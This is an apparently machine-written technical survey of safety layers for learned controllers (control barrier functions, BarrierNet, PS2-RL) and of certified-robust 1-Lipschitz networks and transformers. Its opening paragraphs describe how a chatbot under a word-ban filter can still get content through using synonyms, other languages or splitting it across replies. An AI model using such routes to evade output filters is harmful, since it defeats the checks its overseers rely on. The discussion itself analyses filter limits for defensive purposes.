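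Banning words is a poor way to block a message. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that permitted only other words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 82–95 per cent to 76–86 per cent. They consider this promising for content filtering, because a model can still give its answer without the prohibited words. But most of the message still got through, which is discouraging if the aim is to block it. The mask in this test supplied the synonyms, but a chatbot that writes freely can find its own, switch to another language or spread the content over several replies.

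A designer could restrict a language model to sentences that people have approved in advance. This would provide a real guarantee, but the model would lose most of its usefulness. Alternatively, a second network could classify the meaning of each output and block any it labels harmful. This guarantees only that the system won't output anything the second network labels harmful, and that network has no specification of harm either.

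## Safety layers in controllers for robots and vehicles

A controller measures the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action, such as a motor command, many times a second. An action that does no immediate harm can still leave the machine unable to avoid a collision later. The collisions that Bak and Tran found, for example, came from sequences of ACAS Xu advisories. A safety layer therefore has to limit each action so that a safe action will still exist at every later moment. Control barrier functions are the most common tool for deriving such limits.

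### From a safe region to a limit on each action

Let x be the state and u the action. Most designs assume that the machine moves according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) describes how the machine moves without any action, and g(x) describes the effect of the action. The designer chooses a function h that is non-negative on the safe states and negative elsewhere. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ḣ = ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u). The layer requires that

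∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

for some positive constant α, the rate. If an available action satisfies this condition at every safe state, h is a control barrier function.

Because x is already fixed when the layer computes u, the condition is a linear limit on u, aᵀu ≤ b, with a = −g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = ∇h(x)ᵀf(x) + αh(x). The single-limit formula behind HardNet can enforce this limit, and a quadratic program can enforce several such limits together.

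The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Multiplying h by e^(αt) shows why it never becomes negative. The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the condition keeps non-negative, so the product never decreases. Therefore h(t) ≥ e^(−αt)h(0), and a machine that starts in the safe region stays there.

For example, suppose a cart at position x is on a track with a wall at 10 metres, and it moves at exactly the commanded velocity u, so ẋ = u. With h = 10 − x and α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. At x = 9, the layer cuts a request for 3 metres per second to 1. If the controller keeps requesting 3, the layer keeps lowering the velocity, and t seconds later the cart is e^(−t) metres from the wall, so it never reaches it.

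### Time steps and model errors

The proof assumes that the layer adjusts the action continuously, but a digital controller holds each action until its next step. If the steps last 2 seconds, the cart travels from x = 9 at 1 metre per second and reaches x = 11, a metre beyond the wall. In general, a step of length Δt multiplies the cart's distance from the wall by 1 − αΔt, so the cart stays safe only if αΔt is at most 1.

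Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove a similar result for any smooth barrier function and a machine that moves at the commanded velocity. If αΔt is positive and at most 1, and the machine stays in a bounded region, then after k steps

h(x_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(x₀) − μ/(αΔt).

Here μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line over one step. It is zero for the cart. For a curved barrier, h may dip below zero because of the last term, by an amount that vanishes as the steps get shorter. A designer can allow for this dip by adding a small margin around each obstacle.

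An error in the motion model also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the track slopes slightly, adding 0.5 metres per second that the model leaves out. The layer still allows u = 10 − x, but the cart moves at 10.5 − x. Starting from x = 9, it goes through the wall after 1.1 seconds and settles at 10.5. Raising α to 10 would reduce the overshoot to 0.05 metres, but the control steps could then last no longer than 0.1 seconds.

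If the designer knows that the drift never exceeds 0.5, the layer can subtract that amount and allow only u ≤ 9.5 − x. This restores the guarantee, but when there is no drift, the cart stops half a metre short of the wall. Larger uncertainties require larger margins, which is one reason barrier functions are often considered too cautious.

A rule can also include the length of the control step from the start. For the cart, u ≤ (10 − x)/T is safe if the controller acts at least once every T seconds. With T = 2, it allows 0.5 metres per second at x = 9. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start from rules of this kind with machine-checked safety proofs that cover the motion between control steps. They then use a verifier to show that a trained network always obeys the rule, which proves that the whole system stays safe indefinitely.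 They proved this for some scenarios in a standard test of vertical collision avoidance for aircraft, and mapped the unsafe regions in others. The same rule can also be used to check a controller at run time, whatever its weights.

### Dalal's safety layer and BarrierNet

Much of the work on safety layers comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller, called a policy, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Trial and error is dangerous on a real machine. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted a policy that would never break its limits, even while learning, for applications such as cooling a data centre.

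Their safety layer doesn't need a model of the machine from an engineer. It predicts each safety-relevant quantity, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

next value ≈ current value + g(x)ᵀu.

Dalal and colleagues train a small network to learn g from recorded data, which in their tests came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The prediction is linear in u, so the layer can correct the action with the single-limit formula. They assume that at most one limit needs enforcing at a time, which is reasonable when a robot is usually close to only one obstacle.

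In simulated tasks where an object had to stay inside a bounded region, the reported experiments had no violations during training. The constraints included a small margin from the boundaries because a moving object can't stop instantly. But there is no proof that the method prevents violations. The learned prediction can be wrong, and it covers only one step, so a fast-moving robot could reach a state from which no action is safe.

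Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *BarrierNet*, assuming that the designer knows the equations of motion and training the barrier's parameters. An ordinary barrier function has a fixed rate α. A low α makes a vehicle slow down far from every obstacle, even when it could safely go faster. BarrierNet replaces α with a positive number p that an earlier part of the network computes from observations. For the cart, the limit becomes u ≤ p(10 − x). At x = 9, the cart can move at up to 0.5 metres per second if p is 0.5, and up to 3 metres per second if p is 3.

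The last layer is a quadratic program. The network supplies the values of p and the program's objective, which expresses the network's preferred action, while the equations of motion determine the rest of each limit. Training differentiates through the program with the method Amos and Kolter developed for OptNet, so the network can learn, for instance, to use a low p when an obstacle is moving unpredictably. Training preserves the safety guarantee because the earlier argument also holds when p varies. In that case, h(t) is at least h(0) multiplied by e raised to minus the integral of p over time, which is still positive.

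The argument gets harder when the action is an acceleration, as in most vehicles. The cart's distance from the wall then changes at the rate −v, where v is its speed, and u does not appear in that rate, so the condition puts no limit on u. The usual solution is a high-order barrier, which adds a second function:

h₂ = ḣ + p₁h = p₁(10 − x) − v.

As long as h₂ stays non-negative, so does h. Applying the barrier condition to h₂, with its own rate p₂, gives a limit that does contain the action: u ≤ p₁p₂(10 − x) − (p₁ + p₂)v.

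This limit is valid for constant p₁. If p₁ changes, so does h₂, and the limit needs an extra term for how fast p₁ is changing. Even a change to a more cautious setting can cause a collision. Suppose the cart is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 3 metres per second with p₁ = 2, so that h₂ = 1. If p₁ suddenly falls to 1, h₂ falls to −1. With p₂ = 1, the layer then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and gradually eases off, and the cart reaches the wall after 2 seconds, still moving at 0.14 metres per second. Xiao and colleagues require p to vary continuously with the observations, which rules out sudden jumps if the observations don't jump, but gradual changes still require the extra term.

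### HardNet's vehicle test

Min and Azizan's third test of HardNet-Aff used a simulated vehicle with two elliptical obstacles. The controller sets the vehicle's forward and turning accelerations, so each obstacle needs a high-order barrier. The objective penalises distance from the target, speed and control effort over one second of driving, divided into 50 steps.

The standard filter in the table takes each action from a conventional controller that ignores the obstacles and changes it as little as the barriers allow. The four networks learn a correction to the same controller.

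| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Unconstrained network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

Of the two controllers without violations, HardNet-Aff had by far the lower cost. A violation here means breaking a barrier condition, which is stricter than a requirement to avoid obstacles. In Min and Azizan's plotted example, the penalty-trained network and DC3 also appear to drive around both obstacles.

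The gap between 948 and 519 combines two effects. The standard filter accounts only for the present moment, while the network was trained to lower the cost of the whole drive. A fairer test of the layer would be to train a network without it and add a filter afterwards. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of built-in barrier layer with a separate filter, and both layers performed better. A separate filter that makes the smallest correction now may lead to a much worse position later.

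The test also has as many limits as HardNet-Aff's formula can handle for two actions. Its two obstacles give one limit each, and a third obstacle would break the rank condition.

### Finding a safe region with a backup policy

Each of these designs needs a valid barrier function, which is hard to find for real machines because their motors and brakes have limited power. With p₁ = 1, the high-order barrier lets the cart travel at 10 metres per second when the wall is 10 metres away. Stopping in that distance requires decelerating at 5 metres per second squared or more. If the brakes can provide only 2, the cart will hit the wall, and at some point no available action will satisfy the layer's limit.

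A better safe region consists of the states from which the cart can still stop in time. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the region is v²/4 ≤ 10 − x, and the highest safe speed with 10 metres left is 6.3 metres per second. This region has a simple formula for a cart but not for a drone. Conventional methods compute the region on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

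Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing the region. Their method, PS2-RL, starts from a small base set of states, such as a drone hovering well below a ceiling, in which a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe forever. A backup policy brings the machine into this set from outside it. The method has two training phases and a layer that runs at every control step.

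1. The first phase trains the backup policy by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of βᴺ for reaching the base set safely in N steps, where β is slightly less than 1, and nothing if it fails. It therefore learns to arrive safely and quickly.
2. At every control step, the layer simulates what the backup policy would do over the next T seconds. It also computes how the present action would shift that predicted path.
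3. The layer imposes one barrier condition for each checked point on the path and another that keeps the end of the path in the base set. All of these are linear limits on the present action.
4. A quadratic program finds the permitted action nearest to the one that the main policy requested.
5. The second phase trains the main policy through this layer.

The backup policy's action always satisfies the limits, so the layer always has at least one permitted action if the machine starts in a state from which the backup works. Nobody has to verify the backup network, because the simulation checks whether it works from the present state. A poor backup policy shrinks the permitted region but does not make it unsafe.

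Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle in a lane and a simulated drone flying a vertical loop. They chose target paths that leave the safe region, so a policy has to trade accuracy for safety. The vehicle's target path swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the lane allows only 1.8. The top of the drone's target loop is at 3.5 metres, half a metre above the permitted ceiling. They trained ten policies with each method and ran each policy 1,000 times.

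| Method | Vehicle: sideways error | Safe runs | Drone: position error | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Switching to a backup when needed | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL, with its filter on | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

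Even a vehicle that followed its path perfectly up to the lane limit would have an error of about 0.35 metres, so 0.53 metres is a good result. The heavy penalty produced no violations in 10,000 vehicle runs but a few in the drone runs, which shows why test runs can't replace a proof.

The learned backup helped because it could recover from more states. It could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the drone's loop, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69.3 and 35.5 per cent. CBF-RL did badly on the drone because its high-order barrier could use only thrust to keep the drone below the ceiling, while PS2-RL could also use rotation.

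Yun and colleagues also separated the effect of the layer from that of training with it. When they removed the layer from the trained drone policy, none of the runs were safe. When they added it only as a filter after training, every run was safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger. HardNet's test lacked this comparison, which suggests that training through the layer greatly improves performance but makes no difference to safety.

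The drone has ten state variables and four actions, and its layer enforces 110 limits. A decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls raised the number of limits to 312 and the decision time to 0.82 milliseconds. Training the main policy took about 13 hours on one graphics card.

The proof assumes an exact model of the motion and no random disturbances. The layer checks only a finite number of points on each predicted path, so the proof covers the moments in between only if the motion is smooth and the control steps are fast enough.

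### A hundred drones at once

Training through a barrier layer requires solving and differentiating a quadratic program at every step of every simulated run. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier designs typically handled at most 16 state variables. The paper's own design handles 1,200 state variables and 400 control inputs, enough for 100 drones flying around three obstacles.

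The safety layer computes the safe action by alternately projecting onto two simple sets, as Πnet does. One set is defined by the equations Au + s = b, where u is the action and s is how much room each limit has left. The other is defined by s ≥ 0.

The larger saving comes from how Li and colleagues compute the gradient for training. Differentiating the iteration's final result exactly requires solving a linear system, which Πnet solves approximately. They skip this step and differentiate only the last iteration, treating its input as fixed. The resulting gradient is wrong in size and somewhat wrong in direction, but they prove that following it still lowers the training objective under certain conditions. As with Πnet, the approximation affects only training.

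The table shows the peak graphics memory used in training by three methods that differ in how they compute the gradient.

| Drones | States / actions | Li and colleagues | Differentiating every iteration | CVXPY-based layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 / 20 | 38 MB | 557 MB | 113 MB |
| 30 | 360 / 120 | 235 MB | 4,028 MB | 2,240 MB |
| 100 | 1,200 / 400 | 1,998 MB | over 16 GB | over 16 GB |

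The CVXPY-based layer fit in memory with 30 drones, but training failed. On smaller problems, it sometimes did better than the new method. With 50 simple robots, its average running cost was 75.9, compared with 82.3 for the new method, and the robots finished closer to their targets.

The barrier functions stayed positive throughout the simulated journeys that Li and colleagues checked. But like Πnet's inequalities, the layer's limits hold only to within a tolerance. The proof that the iteration converges also requires HardNet-Aff's rank condition, so it doesn't cover keeping every pair of 100 drones apart, which would add 4,950 limits for 400 actions.

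### Part of the policy or part of the environment

A designer who trains a policy with a safety layer can treat the layer as the last layer of the policy, as PS2-RL does, or as part of the environment. In the second case, the learning algorithm receives only the action the policy requested and the result, so the algorithm needs no changes and the layer doesn't have to be differentiable.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for layers that choose the nearest safe action. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable results are the same. The approaches differ in how well the policy learns because of what they call action aliasing, when a layer turns several unsafe actions into the same safe one. When the cart is at x = 9, for example, requests for 3 and 30 metres per second both become 1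 and earn the same reward.

If the layer is part of the policy, aliasing removes some of the training signal. A request slightly below 3 would still become 1, so the derivative is zero and gives no signal to change the request. With several actions, the signal disappears only in the directions that the layer corrects, but those are where the policy needs to improve. If the layer is part of the environment, the policy is trained with a second network, the critic, which estimates the long-term reward of each action. The critic has to learn that 3 and 30 lead to the same result. Its estimate is imperfect, but it still gives the policy some signal.

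Markgraf and colleagues confirmed experimentally that aliasing does more harm when the layer is part of the policy. The remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A request for 30 then receives a larger penalty than a request for 3, and training pushes the policy to lower both. With a suitable penalty, putting the layer in the policy worked at least as well as putting it in the environment, so it is a reasonable default if the layer is differentiable and the extra computation is acceptable. Otherwise, treating the layer as part of the environment and adding a penalty is simpler and performs almost as well.

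### Barriers learned from data

A barrier function for a walking robot is hard to write down because a fall often begins several steps before the robot hits the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) therefore trains a network to act as the barrier. From runs of a simulated four-legged robot, the network learns to predict whether the robot will fall within H steps of a given state. An extra training term encourages the network's output to obey the barrier condition along safe runs. At each step, a closed-form layer changes the action as little as possible to keep the predicted safety from dropping too fast.

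Several networks make the prediction independently, and the layer gives more weight to pessimistic predictions. It also relaxes its limit by an amount that depends on how much the predictions differ. In simulation, the method reduced falls when Ju and colleagues pushed the robot, disturbed its actions or changed the terrain.

The proof for ordinary barriers shows only that h stays non-negative, which keeps the machine safe only if h is negative in every dangerous state. If a network learned that the cart's wall was at 10.5 metres instead of 10, a layer that enforced this barrier perfectly would still let the cart hit the wall. In Ju and colleagues' design, the labels come from falls in simulation, so the barrier may be wrong about states that the robot never visited. Because the barrier condition is also only a soft constraint in training, their results are evidence of fewer failures but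 do not guarantee safety.

PS2-RL also relies on a learned network, but it checks the network's plan against known equations of motion at every step. Unlike an error in a learned barrier, which can make the robot unsafe, an error in this network makes the robot more cautious.

### Trials on real robots

PS2-RL, the hundred-drone layer and the learned barrier for walking have been tested only in simulation. Yang, Werner and colleagues tested CBF-RL on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, but with the safety filter switched off. They argue that noisy measurements and limited computing power make a filter impractical on such a robot. During training, they use both the filter and a penalty so that the policy learns to avoid unsafe actions by itself.

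They first measured the effect of removing the filter in 1,000 simulated courses, where a simple robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

| Used in training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and did worse without it than a policy trained with no filter. Nearly all the success that remained with the filter off was due to the penalty. Adding the filter during training helped more when the robot's motion was noisy, raising success from 87.6 per cent with the penalty alone to 91.7 per cent with both.

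On the real humanoid, the policy steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. The robot located the obstacles with a camera and treated them as cylinders. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, including steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on steps of that height and stumbled. The finished robot has no safety guarantee, however, because no filter corrects the policy's actions. Even with the filter on, the proof would cover only a simplified model in which the robot is a point that moves at the commanded velocity.

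Markgraf and colleagues also cite experiments on real quadrotors in which penalising corrections in proportion to their size improved the trained policies. These results support the training method, but testing the guarantee would require a real machine with the layer on, known bounds on its model and sensor errors, and disturbances large enough to reach those bounds.

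## Networks built from layers with bounded sensitivity

Designers can make a network robust to small input changes by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole network, which can be used to compute a certified radius for each prediction, meaning a distance within which changes to the input are guaranteed not to change the prediction. A layer that corrects one output at a time can't enforce this robustness, because it depends on comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs.

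### The product rule

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. In a linear step Ax + b, the b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so the constant is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector, which is A's largest singular value. ReLU has a constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart.

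Suppose f has the constant L₁ and a second function g has the constant L₂. Applying g after f gives

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖u − v‖.

When layers are applied in sequence, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If three layers have constants of 2, 3 and 1.5, the network's constant is at most 9.

The Lipschitz constants of activation functions also affect a network's bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects some published values. The constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, although earlier papers gave 1 for each. The older values are safe but make certificates smaller than necessary. An underestimate would be dangerous. GELU, a common activation in transformers, has a constant of about 1.13, and 32 layers of it multiply the bound by about 50, so a designer who assumed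 a constant of 1 would issue false certificates.

### From a margin to a radius

A classifier's margin M at an input is the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. Suppose class i wins, class j is any rival, and an attacker changes the input by δ. The list of scores then changes by some vector d, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower score i and raise score j by the same amount t. Such a change has length √2t and closes the gap by 2t, which is √2 times its length. The attack can therefore close the gap by at most √2L‖δ‖, and class i keeps the highest score as long as

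‖δ‖ < M/(√2L).

For the three-layer network with a bound of 9, a margin of 1.8 gives a radius of 1.8/(1.414 × 9), or 0.14. A 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of only 0.5 has a larger radius of 0.35.

Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, because the designer already has the bound on L. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both M and L by 10, which leaves the radius unchanged. Designers therefore lose nothing by fixing L at 1, as most do.

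### Why the product can be far too high

The product rule can overestimate a network's constant because one layer's worst case may not feed into the next layer's worst case. Suppose matrix A keeps the first of two numbers and replaces the second with 0, while matrix B keeps the second and replaces the first with 0. Each matrix has a largest singular value of 1, so the product of the constants is 1. But applying A and then B turns every input into (0, 0), so the true constant is 0.

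Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call the product of the layers' constants "highly conservative" and compute tighter upper bounds by analysing how consecutive layers interact. They break one large optimization problem into a chain of small ones, so the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. Restricting the bounds to a small region of inputs makes them tighter still.

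However, better estimates of the Lipschitz constant can't make a sensitive network robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image classifier, which falls from 10.2 to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. By the certificate formula, the classifier's true Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24.

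The product of the layers' sensitivity bounds is exact for a chain of linear layers that all preserve length. A square matrix W preserves length if it is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I, because then ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². Orthogonal layers are also easier to train. *LipSSD* (2026), a design for detecting objects in pictures, keeps all the singular values close to 1, because capping only the largest allows the smaller ones to weaken the training signal. A signal that passed through 50 layers, each multiplying it by 0.9, would shrink to about 0.5 per cent of its original size.

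### Three ways to keep a layer at 1

The simplest way to keep a weight matrix W close to orthogonal is to add a penalty to the training error that grows with the size of WᵀW − I. With the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But every training update also changes W to reduce classification errors, and running enough correction steps after each update takes too much computation. The weights therefore end up close to orthogonal, but the penalty doesn't strictly bound the layer's sensitivity.

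A parameterization gives a guarantee by construction. Training adjusts a free matrix V, and a fixed formula converts V into an orthogonal matrix W. One such formula is the Cayley transform. Let S = V − Vᵀ, so that Sᵀ = −S, and let

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. The number xᵀSx equals its own negative, so it is zero, and therefore xᵀ(I + S)x = ‖x‖². This means that (I + S)x is zero only if x is zero. To see that W is orthogonal, multiply it by its transpose:

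WᵀW = (I − S)⁻¹(I + S)(I − S)(I + S)⁻¹.

The two middle factors can be swapped because their product is I − S² in either order, after which everything cancels to leave I. For a 2 × 2 matrix, S has one free number and W is a rotation. Setting that number to 1 gives a quarter turn.

The matrix exponential, I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …, also turns S into an orthogonal matrix, but a program can only add up finitely many terms. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, warn that layers built this way can have a constant above 1. They also found that another method, which approximates a matrix square root in repeated steps, lost orthogonality for some weights even in 64-bit arithmetic.

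Their own block reflector layer needs no repeated approximation:

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

P projects onto the space spanned by V's columns. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. Since P is also symmetric, W = I − 2P satisfies WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P² = I. W is a reflection that reverses every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. V can have few columns, which saves memory and time, but they must be independent for VᵀV to have an inverse. A square V would be useless because W would always equal −I. Producing a rotation takes two of these reflections in a row. In most of Lai and colleagues' comparisons, networks of these layers were slightly more accurate than networks built from other orthogonal layers.

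Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore use a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency, and apply their formula to each matrix. This requires complex numbers, as well as a Fourier transform and its inverse at every layer.

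The remaining approach changes the training updates. W starts out orthogonal, and each update multiplies it by the exponential of a small matrix S with Sᵀ = −S. This exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so W stays on the orthogonal manifold, the curved surface that these matrices form. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces the computation by keeping only the first few terms of the exponential, which is enough because updates to large networks are tiny. For the smallest updates, it uses I + S + S²/2. Multiplying that matrix by its transpose gives I + S⁴/4, so each of these updates stretches W by less than one part in a million. The errors never cancel, because S⁴ can't be negative in any direction, so at the end of each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

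LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel (a grid with one number per position) preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the grid, and reverses its sign if the entry is −1. The proof assumes that numbers shifted past one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of its channels by one position in each of four directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

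### Activations that waste no sensitivity

When every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz, ReLU keeps the network from using all the sensitivity it is allowed. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an ordinary network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and the last layer adds two numbers, and each of these layers has a constant of √2. Scaling both layers so that their constants are 1 changes the output to |x|/2, which halves every margin.

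Adding more ReLU layers with sensitivity bounded by 1 doesn't let a network compute |x|. Since |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, every layer would have to preserve the size of changes in its input. ReLU does this only for active units, and a network whose units are all active is linear.

A network can compute |x| with a Lipschitz constant of 1 at every step if its activation sorts numbers in pairs, putting the larger one first. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), and sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 then gives |x|. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which worked slightly better than sorting pairs.

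Residual layers can restore the lost power even with ReLU. An ordinary residual layer returns x + φ(x), so its bound is 1 plus the constant of φ. If φ has a constant of 1, the bound doubles at each layer and reaches 2⁵⁰ after 50 layers. The following version stays at 1:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The layer's slope is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the slope lie between −1 and 1. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer returns x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x|.

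Brau and colleagues describe proofs that networks of either kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. In the proof for sorting, distance is the largest change in any one number, so the result doesn't automatically apply to Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

### Rewarding margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can classify accurately and still have certified radii close to zero, because ordinary training doesn't produce large enough margins. To certify a radius of 0.14, for example, the margin must be about 0.2. A common remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that this class must outscore the others by more than that amount. GloRo instead adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever the network can't certify its prediction.

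A network can't have large margins on every picture, because the certified radii of two pictures it assigns to different classes can't add up to more than the distance between them. Lai and colleagues argue that a loss that keeps rewarding larger margins on every picture therefore wastes a Lipschitz network's limited capacity. Their loss multiplies each picture's error by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after a similar subtraction and β is a positive constant, so pictures that already have large margins count for less. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with the ordinary loss, 0.275 with a loss that rewarded margin without limit, and 0.284 with theirs.

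### The problem with attention

Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, rely on a layer called attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over products of tokens, so the layer's sensitivity to one token depends on the size of the others.

Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, s and −s, and every trained weight is 1. The output for the first token is 0. Raising that token slightly moves attention weight from −s to s, and the output rises (2s² + 1)/3 times as fast as the token, which is 67 times when s is 10 and 6,667 times when s is 100. Since s can be any number, no constant bounds this rate for every input. A bound exists for inputs of limited size, but Luo and colleagues report that the known bounds grow with both input size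 and the number of tokens.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the dot products in attention with squared distances. This gives a finite constant if the layer's query and key weight matrices are identical, but *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that this restriction makes the model perform worse. LipsFormer instead uses the cosine of the angle between tokens, which doesn't depend on their length. It also divides each residual block's contribution by the number of blocks, N. If each contribution has a constant of at most κ before this division, the network's constant is at most (1 + κ/N)ᴺ, which stays below e^κ at any depth. But LipsFormer doesn't constrain its weight matrices during training, so κ can grow.

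In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a bound throughout training. With a bound below 10, their 145-million-parameter language model reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is useless for certification. On one batch of text, the largest value inside the constrained model that matched it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Constraining the weights evidently kept the values small, but the layer-by-layer bound is far too loose to show this.

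Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, adapt attention to the form of the 1-Lipschitz residual layer by subtracting a small multiple of the weighted average from each token. For inputs of limited size, the result is 1-Lipschitz in the token it updates if the other tokens stay fixed. They also prove that transformers built this way can approximate any single-output function with matching limits on its sensitivity. When the other tokens change too, the Lipschitz constant is finite but can exceed 1. A certificate against an attacker who can edit the whole text would have to use this larger constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

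### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers compare these networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. They scale colour values to between 0 and 1 and usually test at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of block reflector layers, "clean" means ordinary accuracy, and "extra pictures" are training pictures made by an image generator.

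| Network | Parameters | Extra pictures | Clean | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

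At similar sizes, LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at the largest radius. Quadrupling its size improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Extra training images helped both networks greatly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5 per cent to certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data.

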